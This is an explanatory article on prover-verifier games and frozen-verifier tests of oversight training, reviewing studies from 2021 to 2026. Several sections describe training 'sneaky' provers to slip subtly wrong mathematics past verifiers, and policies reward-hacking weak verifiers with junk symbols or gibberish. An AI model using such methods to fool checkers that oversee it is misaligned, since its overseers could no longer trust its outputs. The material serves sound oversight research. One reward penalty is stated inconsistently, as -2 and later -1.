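# Training new adversarial provers against a frozen verifier to test whether oversight training converged

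## What the test does and what it is meant to detect

A prover-verifier game trains two machine-learning models against each other so that the weaker one learns to check the stronger one's work. The stronger model, the prover, writes a solution or an argument and tries to have it accepted. The weaker model, the verifier, scores whether the solution is correct. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced the game with powerful but untrusted systems in mind, because people may have to judge answers from these systems that they could not produce themselves. In debate, a closely related method, two models argue before a judge, which takes the verifier's place.

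One way to test whether a verifier deserves trust after training is to freeze its weights and train a new prover solely to get wrong answers past it. If the new prover succeeds, the original training had not reached its intended state. If it fails, that is evidence that the training did reach that state, but the strength of the evidence depends on how capable the new prover was and how long it was trained.

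### A school problem, a large model and a small one

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, played the game with language models on school mathematics. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), gives an example problem. If Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Aliya is 3, how old is the father? Shawna is 9, so he is 45. The prover was a large model from the GPT-4 family. The verifier came from the same family, but its initial training used about a thousandth as much computation.

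The large model is instructed to act as either a helpful prover or a sneaky prover. Both earn reward for solutions that the verifier scores highly, but the helpful prover's solutions must be correct and the sneaky prover's must be incorrect. In a problem about ages, the first-round sneaky prover correctly found that Shawna is 9 but then claimed that 5 times 9 is 36. By the third round, it was multiplying Aliya's age by five instead of three, which made Shawna 15 and her father 75. A verifier that checked only the arithmetic would catch the first error but miss the second, because every multiplication in the later solution is correct.

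In each round of training, the verifier first learns to predict correctness from a set of labelled solutions. The provers then train against that verifier, and their new solutions are added to the set for the next round. An exploit that worked in one round therefore tends to fail in the next, and the sneaky prover has to find another. According to OpenAI, the rounds stop when the sneaky prover has run out of wrong answers that fool the verifier.

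### Completeness and soundness

The verifier gives each solution $z$ to a problem $x$ a score $v(x,z)$ between 0 and 1. It is complete if it accepts the correct solutions that a helpful prover writes, meaning $v(x,z)=1$ for every such $z$. It is sound if no prover in a stated class can get an incorrect solution accepted, meaning $v(x,z')=0$ for every incorrect $z'$ that a prover in the class could write.

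The choice of prover class matters a lot. Kirchner and colleagues restrict it to provers from the same model family as the helpful one, because they want to know whether one system can trust another of a certain size, architecture and training. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, are stricter and require the verifier to reject every possible incorrect solution, whatever wrote it. They also change the definition of completeness to count only the problems that the helpful prover gets right. The 2024 definition requires that prover to solve every problem as well as convince the verifier, which mixes up the prover's skill with the verifier's reliability. Kim and Lee's version is more useful for testing the verifier, because a helpful prover that solves 60% of its problems can still have every correct solution accepted.

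Trained networks don't reach 0 and 1 exactly, so both properties come with error rates. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, let the verifier reject a true claim with probability up to $\epsilon_c$ and accept a false one with probability up to $\epsilon_s$, and they call the system valid only if $\epsilon_c+\epsilon_s<1$. This condition excludes a verifier that rejects everything ($\epsilon_c=1$, $\epsilon_s=0$), one that accepts everything ($\epsilon_c=0$, $\epsilon_s=1$), and one that tosses a coin ($\epsilon_c=\epsilon_s=1/2$), because in each case the two rates add up to exactly 1.

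Some hand-built checks can be proved sound, so testing them doesn't require an attacker. In an example from *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), a language model claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts, and the organiser breaks the claim into $J$ requirements and checks one at random in each round. If the claim is false, each check passes with probability at most $1-1/J$, whatever the model says and however it adapts. If there are ten requirements and the organiser makes no mistakes, the chance that a false claim passes 22 checks in a row is below one in ten. Nobody has a bound like that for a neural network that reads a worked solution and outputs a score, so its soundness has to be tested by experiment.

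### Where training is supposed to end up

A best response is the strategy that does best against a fixed opponent. In a Nash equilibrium, each side plays a best response to the other, so neither gains by changing alone. Some Nash equilibria are useless as targets for training. Suppose that both provers give numerical answers without working, half of them right, and that the verifier, which is too small to solve the problem itself, scores every answer at one half. A prover gains nothing by showing its working, because the verifier ignores it, and the verifier gains nothing by looking for working, because the provers show none. Anil and colleagues call this kind of failure a coordination problem, because neither player can adopt a better protocol on its own.

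In a verifier-leading Stackelberg equilibrium, the verifier first commits to the scoring rule that gives it the best result when the provers play their best responses. In the bare-number game, it could commit to accepting only solutions whose steps it can follow. The helpful prover's best response would then be to write out the steps, and the verifier would do better than before, so the bare-number outcome cannot be an equilibrium of this kind. The designers want an honest equilibrium, in which the verifier accepts correct solutions and deception gains the prover nothing.

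Anil and colleagues proved that, in an idealised version of the game, reaching a verifier-leading equilibrium is both necessary and sufficient for a complete and sound protocol. Kirchner and colleagues proved a similar theorem for the helpful and sneaky roles, assuming that a prover can be any deterministic mapping from problems to solutions. They note that language models are probabilistic and cover only some of those mappings. Hammond and Adam-Day relaxed the restrictions that Anil and colleagues' 2021 proof placed on both sides' strategies, and showed that there is then a problem for which a valid protocol exists but reaching a verifier-leading equilibrium is neither necessary nor sufficient for finding one. It therefore seems safer to measure the two error rates than to infer completeness and soundness from a claim that training reached an equilibrium.

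Training directly towards a Stackelberg equilibrium is computationally awkward, so Anil and colleagues trained towards a Nash equilibrium and proposed the frozen-verifier test to check afterwards whether it was also a verifier-leading Stackelberg equilibrium. Freezing the verifier commits it to its rule, and training a new prover against it approximates the prover's best response. If the verifier still makes no errors, no other rule could have achieved a lower loss. Errors mean that the verifier has some exploitability, which is how much worse it does against its strongest opponent than the best result it could have guaranteed itself.

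### Why high accuracy during training is weak evidence

By the end of training, the verifier may classify nearly every solution correctly. Anil and colleagues warn that it may only have learned the prover's "tell", a surface feature of the messages that happens to correlate with the correct label.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each prover writes half of the solutions, the helpful prover is right 95% of the time, and the sneaky prover is wrong 95% of the time. If their styles are recognisably different, a verifier can be 95% accurate by accepting the helpful style and rejecting the sneaky one, without checking any multiplication. That verifier would always accept the wrong answer "the father is 75" from a new attacker that wrote in the helpful style.

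Kirchner and colleagues looked for this in their own game. They trained a very small classifier to guess which of the two provers had written a given solution, and measured how often it ranked a random helpful solution above a random sneaky one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). The figure was close to 1 by the end of the first round, but stayed near 0.5 throughout the last. Under a different reward, which put giving the assigned kind of answer (right or wrong) ahead of convincing the verifier, the provers remained easy to tell apart, and the sneaky prover did not consistently need more steps to succeed in later rounds. They hypothesize that once the styles separate, the verifier learns little about correctness from further samples. A figure near 0.5 rules out the shortcuts that a very small classifier can learn, but a larger verifier might still be using a subtler one.

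The sneaky prover may also have stopped finding flaws that are still there. Reinforcement learning strengthens what a model already does occasionally, so it can't reinforce an exploit the prover never tries. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, rewarding whatever the verifier accepted, and had GPT-4o, a larger model, judge samples of its answers as a check. Their verifiers only had to compare each answer with a reference answer, which is easier than the verifier's job in the Shawna example. One verifier combined a rule-based checker with a small off-the-shelf model as backup, and its rewards stayed close to GPT-4o's verdicts throughout training. But when the researchers tested the small model with hand-made junk answers on 471 problems, it accepted empty symbols, such as a lone opening brace, 23.6%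 of the time and gibberish 20.8% of the time. They suspect that the model in training was too weak to discover these exploits.

The same experiments are evidence against relying on accuracy. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned that small model to be a better verifier. On a fixed set of labelled answers, its average precision, the share of accepted answers that were right, rose from 0.68 to 0.73, and its recall, the share of right answers accepted, rose from 0.49 to 0.62. But it did worse than before when used in training. After about 450 iterations, the rewards it gave rose sharply and stopped matching GPT-4o's verdicts, because the model being trained had learned to output single symbols or long stretches of nonsense. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a milder version of this problem on medical and science questions, with a verifier that agreed with a reference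 panel of judges 92% of the time. A model trained against that verifier still received credit that the panel refused, and the problem was worse with a weaker verifier. The panel is fallible, so the size of the gap is approximate. Some gap is unsurprising, because an accuracy figure averages over the solutions that models ordinarily write, while an attacker chooses which solutions the verifier sees.

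### The procedure

1. Stop the training. Keep the final verifier, and keep the helpful prover too, because the last step needs it.
2. Freeze the verifier. From now on it scores solutions and learns nothing, so an exploit that works today still works tomorrow.
3. Start a new attacker.
4. Reward the attacker for wrong answers that the verifier accepts. This takes some trusted way of knowing that an answer is wrong; Kirchner and colleagues used a program that compares the final answer with the known one. In their game, Kim and Lee also hand the sneaky side the right answer, which spares it from having to solve the problem in order to avoid solving it.
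5. Spend a stated attack budget, in training steps, samples or compute. An alternative is to fix a criterion of success in advance and report the steps to exploit, the number of training steps that the attacker needs to meet it.
6. Measure false acceptances on held-out problems, that is, the share of the attacker's wrong solutions that the verifier accepts on problems that neither side trained on.
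7. Measure separately how many correct solutions from the helpful prover the same verifier accepts, at the same threshold.

A common variant of step 4 uses a score-only attacker, which is rewarded for the verifier's score whether or not its answer is right. This attack is less targeted, since the attacker may learn to score well by writing correct solutions, but it matches how people ordinarily train a model against a learned reward.

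The count in step 6 requires a way to judge correctness independently of the verifier. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) has an unusually clean setup, in which a model trains against a deliberately degraded verifier while an exact one scores every output, so the gap between reward and truth is visible at each step. School mathematics comes fairly close, but a program that compares final answers counts a solution as correct even if it reaches the right answer through two errors that cancel out. The test therefore can't show whether the verifier would notice bad reasoning that ends in a right answer.

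Step 7 is necessary even though the attack is over by then, because a verifier that rejects everything has a false-acceptance rate of zero against any attacker with any budget. Such a verifier is useless, since it rejects 45 as readily as 75. Milder cases are more likely to mislead, such as a verifier that has learned to give all long solutions low scores, or an experimenter who raises the acceptance threshold until the attacks stop working. Without step 7, the test would also miss the bare-number equilibrium, where the attacker gains nothing by training and only a comparison with the scores of correct solutions reveals that the verifier cannot tell them from the attacker's.

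Anil and colleagues, who ran the first such tests on small networks, reported the frozen verifier's precision and recall separately. Recall corresponds to step 7. Precision can be misleading as a substitute for step 6, because it depends on the share of solutions that are correct. A verifier that accepts 90% of correct solutions and 10% of incorrect ones always has a false-acceptance rate of 10%, but its precision is 90% if half of the solutions are correct and 50% if only a tenth are.

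### Three kinds of attacker

The easiest attacker to train is the old prover, trained further against the frozen verifier. This is close to a direct test for a Nash equilibrium, since if the prover can improve against the fixed verifier, the pair was not at one. The old prover already writes fluent solutions and has partly learned what the verifier scores highly. But if the original game left it stuck in a narrow set of strategies, a few thousand more steps may not get it out, and the verifier has already been trained on many of its solutions.

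A new prover from a fresh start does not have this problem. It starts as the model was before the game, already able to do school mathematics, rather than with random weights. In the 2024 game, the provers returned to this starting point at the beginning of every round and faced a fixed verifier until the round ended, so each round was already much like the test. However, one network played both the helpful and sneaky roles, and learning to be helpful may have interfered with learning to deceive. Kirchner and colleagues trained separate, sneaky-only provers to remove that doubt. The number of training steps a sneaky prover needs within the game is weaker evidence. Kim and Lee found that their sneaky prover took longer to find convincing false proofs in the second round than in the first, and concluded that the verifier had become more robust, but they were comparing two rounds with the game's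 own adversary.

Direct search over messages does not require a prover. For each problem, it repeatedly alters a message to raise the verifier's score. Anil and colleagues started from the prover's output and used a standard numerical optimiser, which was possible because their messages were lists of numbers. This kind of search is harder with language models because text is made of discrete tokens, which can't be adjusted in such small steps. A crude substitute is to sample many wrong solutions and keep the one the verifier scores highest.

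Search and training test different versions of soundness. Training an attacker tests soundness under the 2024 definition, because it looks for a prover of a certain kind whose single policy can fool the verifier across many problems. Search can treat each problem separately and may find a message that no prover would write, which bears on Kim and Lee's stricter condition. A verifier can therefore withstand a trained attacker but fail under search, and how much that failure matters depends on whether anyone expects to meet such messages in use.

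## The first frozen-verifier tests, on small networks

Anil and colleagues ran their frozen-verifier test on two toy problems, one of which needed only a laptop. In both, the prover always argues for "yes", so it is helpful when yes is correct and sneaky otherwise. A single attacker is therefore enough to measure both kinds of error.

### The two tasks

The first task is named after the binary erasure channel, a textbook model of a communication line on which a bit either arrives intact or gets lost. The prover receives one bit and sends the verifier one of 16 tokens. The verifier sees only the token and has to decide whether the bit is 1. The prover cannot send token 1 when the bit is 0, or token 0 when the bit is 1. The other tokens are available in both cases, so they prove nothing. The sound rule is to accept token 1 and reject everything else, and a prover facing that rule does best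 by sending token 1 whenever it can.

Training two networks as partners gives them no particular incentive to find this rule. As a baseline, Anil and colleagues trained pairs collaboratively, rewarding the prover when the verifier got the answer right. Suppose such a pair settles on token 7 for "the bit is 1" and token 12 for "the bit is 0". The verifier is then always right with this prover, but a new prover can send token 7 when the bit is 0, and the verifier will accept it.

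The second task, FindThePlus, uses 10 by 10 images of red and blue pixels, each containing exactly one plus sign, three pixels across. The prover argues that the plus is blue. (One sentence of the paper swaps the colours, which doesn't affect the test.) The verifier sees only the pixels inside four windows, which it places using the prover's message, a list of 32 numbers. A linear classifier then decides from those pixels whether the plus is blue. The trained prover sends the location of the plus if it is blue, and otherwise directs the windows to whichever patch looks most convincing.

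Both tasks include evidence that the prover cannot forge. In one task, it can't send token 1 for the wrong bit, and in the other, it can choose where the verifier looks but can't change the pixels. A sound rule therefore exists by design, and the experiments test whether training finds it. The school mathematics that Kirchner and colleagues later used lacks this safeguard, because a sneaky prover can write any sentence that a helpful one can.

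### The two attacks

In one attack, Anil and colleagues froze the verifier and trained the prover for 500 more steps with Adam, a standard optimiser for neural networks. They found this was enough to bring the prover close to convergence. They continued training the prover from the original game rather than starting a new one, so it may have stayed stuck in its old strategies. That risk is small on the token task, which has few other strategies to find, and larger on FindThePlus.

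The other attack searched directly over messages, starting from the prover's own. It used L-BFGS, an optimiser that chooses each step by using recent steps to estimate how the verifier's score curves. Anil and colleagues allowed at most 300 steps, but the search almost always stopped earlier because the message or the gradient had become nearly stationary, so a higher limit would have changed little. The search could still have stopped at a local peak and missed a more convincing wrong message elsewhere. Anil and colleagues acknowledge that the verifier might accept incorrect proofs that are difficult to find.

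Anil and colleagues had a theoretical reason for using both attacks. They classify prover-verifier games by the order in which three things happen: the verifier fixes its strategy, the prover fixes its strategy, and the problem is revealed. Freezing the verifier puts its move first. Training the prover further then matches the order *verifier, prover, problem*, because the prover's weights are fixed before the image is revealed. Optimising messages matches *verifier, problem, prover*, because the attacker chooses each message after seeing the image. Of the eight orders they considered, these are the only two that their verifier-leading theorem covers.

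The second order favours the attacker, because a perfect search on each image would do at least as well as the best possible prover. However, L-BFGS is not guaranteed to search perfectly.

### Results, and a mislabelled column

On the token task, the verifier trained in the game had a precision and recall of 1.0 against both attacks. On FindThePlus, it had a precision and recall of 1.0 against the retrained prover, and a precision of 0.99 and recall of 1.0 against optimised messages. Anil and colleagues report that the collaboratively trained verifiers had a precision of 0.0 and recall of 1.0 on both tasks, under both attacks.

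That last pair of figures is impossible. A verifier with a recall of 1 accepts every correct claim, so its precision must be above zero. Even a verifier that accepts everything has a precision of 0.5 when half of the claims are correct. Its specificity, the share of incorrect claims that it rejects, is zero. Anil and colleagues write "precision" in the column headings and the main text but "specificity" in the captions to both tables, so the 0.0 is almost certainly a specificity. It means that the collaboratively trained verifiers accepted every false claim the attackers made.

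The relabelling barely affects the other results. Precision and specificity both equal 1 when the verifier accepts no false claims. If the 0.99 is a specificity, the verifier accepted 1% of false claims. If it is a precision, the rate is still about 1%, assuming the test images were split evenly as the training images were, because the false-acceptance rate $f$ then satisfies $1/(1+f)=0.99$.

The collaborative baseline shows that the attacks can find a flaw, because the same 500 steps of training and the same search completely broke a verifier trained without an adversary. But that verifier failed on every false claim, so its flaw was about as easy to find as possible. The baseline provides little evidence about whether the attacks would find a weakness that affects one image in a thousand.

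When the bit is 0 in the token task, the prover has only 15 tokens to choose from, so an experimenter could test the frozen verifier on every one instead of relying on the attacker's skill. FindThePlus messages are continuous and can't all be tested, so the result depends on how well the optimiser searched.

It is also unclear how far the success carries over to other tasks. Hammond and Adam-Day tried the same one-message form of the game on a different small problem, deciding whether two graphs have the same structure, and the verifier's accuracy did not improve. They attribute this mainly to the task. The easy way to check a prover's claim is to pick a node in one graph and ask for its counterpart in the other, but the verifier cannot ask questions in this form of the game. Both 2021 tasks had a short proof that fit in a single message.

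### Choosing the checkpoint with the same attack

Anil and colleagues explain in the appendix to the 2021 paper that the FindThePlus verifier's performance "tends to fluctuate all throughout training", so they reported the checkpoint (a saved copy of the networks from one moment in training) with the highest accuracy against optimised messages. They also ran the training with four random seeds, which set the networks' initial weights and other chance elements, and reported the best of the four runs. The 0.99 is therefore a maximum over many checkpoints and four runs, and they used the same attack to select the verifier and to measure its accuracy.

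The token task has a milder version of the same problem. Anil and colleagues ran the training until the frozen verifier's precision and recall reached 1. The 1.0 in the results was therefore the stopping condition, and a run that met it would have given the same figure even if the verifier would have got worse with further training. But they also proved, for this task and not for FindThePlus, that gradient descent with suitable learning rates converges to the correct rule, which is an independent reason to expect the verifier to stay correct.

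One verifier with a recall of 1.0 and a false-acceptance rate near 1% is enough to show that this architecture can represent a rule that withstands these attacks, and that training can reach it. Selection alone can't have produced the gap between 0.99 and 0.0, because some checkpoint did score 0.99. But a maximum doesn't show whether training settled on a robust verifier or only passed through one. The published table would look the same whether the four runs ended with specificities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.98 and 0.97, or with 0.60, 0.50, 0.40 and 0.30 after one of them had briefly reached 0.99.

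Game theorists have names for this difference. Cai, Farina and colleagues (2025), in *On Separation Between Best-Iterate, Random-Iterate, and Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games*, study two-player games in which one side's loss is the other's gain. They measure the distance from equilibrium by the duality gap. If the first player uses strategy $x$ to minimise a loss $x^\top A y$ and the second uses $y$ to maximise it, the gap is

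$$\text{gap}(x,y)=\max_{y'} x^\top A y'-\min_{x'} x'^\top A y.$$

This gap is the total that the two players could gain if each switched to a best response, and it is zero only at a Nash equilibrium. If the verifier is the first player, the first term is the verifier's loss against the strongest possible opponent, which a frozen-verifier test tries to estimate. In a run of $T$ training steps, last-iterate convergence concerns the gap at step $T$, random-iterate convergence the average gap over all steps, and best-iterate convergence the smallest gap at any step. The FindThePlus figure is a best-iterate result.

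The three can behave differently even when each player has only two options. Cai and colleagues analysed a standard learning rule, optimistic multiplicative weights update, on games of this size whose equilibrium mixes both options for both players. They proved that the smallest gap so far shrinks at least as fast as a constant times $T^{-1/6}$, with the same constant for all these games. The gap at the latest step has no such guarantee. In one family of games, controlled by a small number $\delta$, the gap stays above a fixed size for roughly $1/\delta$ consecutive steps. Since the best-iterate guarantee still applies, for small enough $\delta$ the players must have come close to equilibrium before those steps began. The rule eventually settles in every game of this kind, but there is always another game in which it takes longer. Coming close to equilibrium once is therefore not enough to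 infer that training settled, though this doesn't prove that the FindThePlus verifier left a good strategy, because neural networks are far from two-option games.

Image classifiers give an idea of how large the difference between the best and final checkpoints can be. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, trained classifiers to withstand small, deliberately chosen changes to an image's pixels, and attacked them throughout training. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the lowest error rate under attack was 43.2%, but the average over the last five passes through the data was 51.4%. On ImageNet, a larger and harder set, the figures were 62.7% and 85.5%. Another method, TRADES, had a published error rate of 43.4% on CIFAR-10. This looked like a clear advance over the older method Rice and colleagues used, until they chose the older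 method's checkpoint in the same way and got 43.2%. Overfitting to the training images caused the decline in their experiments, but the fluctuation in FindThePlus may have another cause. Anil and colleagues don't report how large the fluctuations were, so the final FindThePlus verifier could be nearly as good as the best one or much worse.

Picking the best of four seeds adds a further upward bias, and its size depends on how much the runs differ. *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, a 2026 survey of 2,047 benchmark datasets, found that reporting the best of five seeds raised the score of random forests, which rely heavily on chance, by an average of 0.012 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The gain was zero for logistic regression, which gives the same result whatever the seed. Reinforcement learning results can vary far more. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) split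 ten runs of one algorithm, identical except for their seeds, into two groups of five, and the groups' average learning curves looked like those of different algorithms. Training two networks against each other seems more likely to resemble reinforcement learning in this respect, but this can't be checked without the other three FindThePlus results.

Sampling error makes both problems worse. A verifier that accepts 2% of false claims has about a 13% chance of making no errors on a test of 100 false claims. Among 20 equally flawed checkpoints, each tested on its own 100 claims, the chance that at least one makes no errors is about 94%. FindThePlus images are very easy to generate, so a large test set would make this effect small. It would be harder to avoid where each false claim is a long solution that somebody has to check.

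Someone who wants a verifier to use can still keep the best checkpoint and ignore what training did afterwards. That checkpoint then needs a new attack, on new images and from new starting messages, because its score in the attack that selected it is biased upwards. The retrained-prover result on FindThePlus comes closer to such a check, since Anil and colleagues chose the checkpoint by its resistance to optimised messages. They add that the verifier had reached perfect precision against a retrained prover well before that checkpoint. The check isn't fully independent, because a verifier that resists optimised messages will probably resist a prover network too.

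To support a claim that training converged, a paper needs to report the score of the last checkpoint, or of one chosen in advance, for every seed. Rice and colleagues report both the best and the final error rates, and Hammond and Adam-Day give the spread over ten seeds. Anil and colleagues warn that deploying a system trained this way before it reaches equilibrium could lead to unexpected behaviour.

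## Sneaky language-model provers trained against frozen verifiers

Kirchner and colleagues ran frozen-verifier tests on language models at OpenAI and published the results in July 2024. Their models are far weaker than current ones, so the step counts they report matter less than how those counts changed from round to round.

They set themselves the modest standard of a low false-positive rate on attacks found with "limited amounts of optimization", and they compared verifiers by how well each resisted several such attacks.

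### How each round produces a verifier

The team took problems from GSM, a set of grade-school mathematics questions, and added 100,000 more generated by ChatGPT. They randomly assigned half of the problems to the prover and half to the verifier, so the two models never trained on the same problem.

Each round first trains the verifier from the same initial weights, with the same amount of training and the same number of solutions per problem. In round 0, all of these solutions come from the untrained prover. In later rounds, solutions from earlier rounds' provers replace some of them, with equal numbers of right and wrong solutions from each prover. The prover also restarts each round, so the round-1 and round-4 verifiers differ only in the mix of solutions they were trained on.

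The verifier learns by comparing solutions. It gives each solution $z$ to a problem $x$ a score $V(x,z)$, which can be any real number. For a right solution $z_+$ and a wrong solution $z_-$ to the same problem, the main part of the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(V(x,z_+)-V(x,z_-)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. (The paper leaves out the minus sign but describes the objective correctly.) The loss is about 0.69 when the two scores are equal, and about 0.05 when the right solution scores 3 points higher. A second term, $\lambda V(x,z)^2$, keeps the scores centred on zero. Without it, the verifier could add 100 to every score for one problem and its loss would stay the same.

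This kind of loss teaches the verifier to rank solutions, so the verifier has no built-in threshold for accepting them. Because an experimenter can't simply count the wrong solutions it accepts, Kirchner and colleagues compared the verifier's scores for the attacker's solutions with its scores for correct solutions from the helpful prover.

Within each round, the helpful and sneaky provers got steadily better at convincing the verifier. In the first few rounds, the sneaky prover eventually wrote wrong solutions that scored at least as high as the helpful prover's correct ones. It needed more steps to do this as the rounds went on, which suggests that the verifier was improving.

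But the sneaky role shared its network with the helpful one, which may have slowed it down. The roles differed only in their prompts, and the sneaky prompt specified a "dishonest mode" and called for a subtle flaw that changed the answer. The helpful prover's accuracy dropped towards the end of each round. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the shared weights caused this, so they also trained separate sneaky-only provers, each against a frozen verifier.

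### Three rewards for the attacker

They ran the attack with three different rewards. The main game had used *signed relative convincingness*. It depends on $V'$, which is a solution's score minus the average score of the batch of solutions that the prover wrote for the same problem. For a sneaky prover, the reward is

$$R_{\text{SRC}}=\begin{cases}V' & \text{if the solution is wrong and } V'>0,\\ -V' & \text{if the solution is right and } V'>0,\\ -1 & \text{if } V'\le 0.\end{cases}$$

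*Correctness-gated convincingness* pays the verifier's score for a wrong solution and a fixed penalty for a right one. Kirchner and colleagues set the penalty at $-2$, which in practice was lower than any score the verifier gave:

$$R_{\text{CGC}}=\begin{cases}V & \text{if the solution is wrong},\\ -2 & \text{if the solution is right}.\end{cases}$$

The score-only attacker receives $R=V$. Kirchner and colleagues call this *goodharting*, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when people start to optimise it.

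The rewards differ most on solutions that are right and convincing, or wrong and unconvincing. Suppose an attacker writes four solutions to the problem about Shawna's father, who is 45, and the verifier gives them the invented scores below. The average score is zero, so $V'$ equals $V$.

| Solution | Verifier's score | Signed relative | Correctness-gated | Score only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "75" (wrong) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
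| "45" (right) | 0.5 | −0.5 | −2 | 0.5 |
| "36" (wrong) | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| "45", badly written (right) | −1.5 | −1 | −2 | −1.5 |

All three rewards are highest for the convincing wrong answer, 75. Under signed relative convincingness, the attacker scores higher with a fairly convincing right answer than with an unconvincing wrong one. The correctness-gated reward reverses that order. Kirchner and colleagues chose the flat penalty of $-1$ to prioritise convincing the verifier over playing the assigned role. The penalty violates an assumption of their equilibrium theorem, but they found that training converged better with it.

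Using the main game's reward isolates the effect of the shared weights, because little else about the sneaky prover changes. The correctness-gated attack tests whether the verifier's robustness carries over to a reward its opponents never trained on.

The signed and correctness-gated attackers count as successful when 95% of their solutions are wrong and those wrong solutions score as high, on average, as the correct solutions of the same round's helpful prover. The score-only attacker counts as successful when fewer than 20% of its answers are right. It starts out fairly good at these problems, so falling below 20% means that training on the verifier's score has eliminated most of its correct answers.

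An attack can do damage without meeting these demanding criteria. A score-only attack counts as a failure even if 70% of the attacker's answers are wrong. Comparing averages can also hide a weakness. If a tenth of an attacker's wrong solutions outscore a typical correct one but the rest score badly, the average stays low and the attack fails, even though anyone relying on the verifier would regularly see wrong solutions rated highly. Because the criteria differ between the two kinds of attack, a score-only attacker that takes 3,000 steps to succeed hasn't necessarily faced a weaker verifier than a correctness-gated attacker that takes 5,000.

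### How many steps the attackers needed

Kirchner and colleagues trained new sneaky provers to attack frozen verifiers of several sizes, taken from training rounds 0 to 4. They measured a verifier's size by the computation used for its initial training, as a fraction of the prover's. Each attacker could train for up to 8,000 steps. In the games that produced the verifiers, provers trained for 4,000 steps a round, so an attacker could train for twice as long as any prover whose solutions the verifier had learned from.

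All three attackers needed more steps against verifiers from later rounds, and larger verifiers were harder to exploit. At relative size $10^{-2}$, no attack succeeded within 8,000 steps against any verifier after round 0. The score-only and signed-reward attackers could exploit the verifier of relative size $10^{-3}$ until round 4. The paper gives the individual counts only in a graph.

The round-0 verifier was trained only on the untrained prover's natural mistakes. At size $10^{-2}$, one round of training on deliberately misleading solutions was therefore enough to stop these attackers from exploiting the verifier. At $10^{-3}$, the verifier was still exploitable after three more rounds.

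The rising counts show that the earlier rounds had not converged. All verifiers of one size start from the same weights and get the same amount of training. If the round-1 verifier had already been the best this procedure could produce, training on a new mix of solutions could not have made the next one harder to exploit.

The counts measure how long an exploit takes to find, not how bad it is, so they don't show how close the later verifiers came to being sound. Suppose one verifier is defeated after 2,000 steps and its successor after 6,000. An attacker that trains for 8,000 steps defeats both by the same criterion. The new training data may have removed flaws, or it may only have left ones that reinforcement learning takes longer to find. Kirchner and colleagues describe the trend as an increase in the compute needed to train a successful attacker, and the evidence supports no stronger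 claim. At size $10^{-2}$, it doesn't support even that claim after round 1, because every later attack reached the step limit.

The trend could look stronger than it is because the signed and correctness-gated attackers have to match the helpful prover of the same round, which has itself been trained to convince the verifier. If the helpful prover's solutions become more convincing from round to round, these attackers have to become more convincing too, even if the verifier catches no more errors. This can't be the whole explanation, because the score-only attacker also needed more steps in later rounds, and its criterion doesn't involve the helpful prover.

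The other feature is selection, which also affected the 2021 experiments. Kirchner and colleagues tuned the share of solutions that came from each earlier round, judging each setting by whether robustness in training rose across rounds. They did this for the signed reward at size $10^{-3}$, so a rising count there partly reflects that selection. They reused the same setting at other sizes, so the result at $10^{-2}$ is cleaner evidence. They note that other sizes and rewards might have done better if tuned separately.

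The researchers also tested the verifiers without training an attacker. For each test problem, they sampled up to 2,560 solutions from the helpful prover, kept equal numbers of right and wrong ones, and checked whether the solution the verifier scored highest was right. Picking at random would be right half the time, regardless of the number of solutions. Verifiers from later rounds did better. This is a weaker test than a trained attack because the wrong solutions weren't written to fool the verifier. Each verifier also scored solutions from its own round's prover, so part of the gain may have come from clearer solutions.

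In later rounds, the solutions that fooled the verifier had fewer and more local flaws. One from round 0 calculated 3 times 60 as 150 and then 150 minus 110 as 33. One from round 3, about two flatmates sharing the cost of paint, correctly added up 1,150 square feet of wall but then divided by the 400 that a gallon covers to get 3.25 instead of 2.875. This meant buying four gallons instead of three, and every later step followed correctly from that one error. When GPT-4 graded short portions of the sneaky solutions, its average marks were higher in later rounds, but its lowest mark for a solution stayed very low, so a stronger model could still find the flaws.

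Kirchner and colleagues call their attacks "far from complete" and say there is no simple way to establish that a verifier resists every sneaky prover in the model family. They suggest adding standard attacks from the adversarial robustness literature, including ones that use the verifier's weights. They also gave their own attackers a small penalty for drifting from the initial model, which discourages the stranger text that an unrestricted attacker might find.

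### Games that did not harden the verifier

The main game worked similarly with verifiers between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's size, but broke down outside that range. With a verifier $10^{-4}$ times the prover's size, training became unstable, and the provers were weak and wrote solutions that were hard to follow. A round-0 solution to the problem about Shawna's father opened with paragraphs of empty phrases about introducing useful concepts and concluded that "he paid a total of 385 dollars".

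Training failed in a different way when the verifier was as large as the prover. The prover became good at the problems but wrote illegible solutions, and the verifier did not become more robust from round to round. Kirchner and colleagues can't rule out badly chosen training settings in either case, but they also suspect deeper causes. A very small verifier may be unable to check the mathematics at all, and when the two models are nearly the same, the prover may predict the verifier's mistakes more easily. Larger verifiers were harder to exploit at the sizes where the game worked, but that trend can't be extended to a verifier as large as the prover.

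The choice of reward mattered too. When the team ran the whole game with the correctness-gated reward, the sneaky prover needed fewer steps to succeed in round 3 than in round 1, and the number of steps began to rise only from round 5. This was also the game in which the helpful and sneaky provers stayed easy to tell apart. The fixed penalty probably contributes to that separation, because it pushes one role towards right answers and the other towards wrong ones before either has learned to convince anyone.

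The same reward is still useful for training an attack. A prover trained only to be sneaky has no helpful counterpart to diverge from, and a frozen verifier can't be trained into errors by its solutions. Kirchner and colleagues consider this attack a strong test of verifiers trained with the signed reward.

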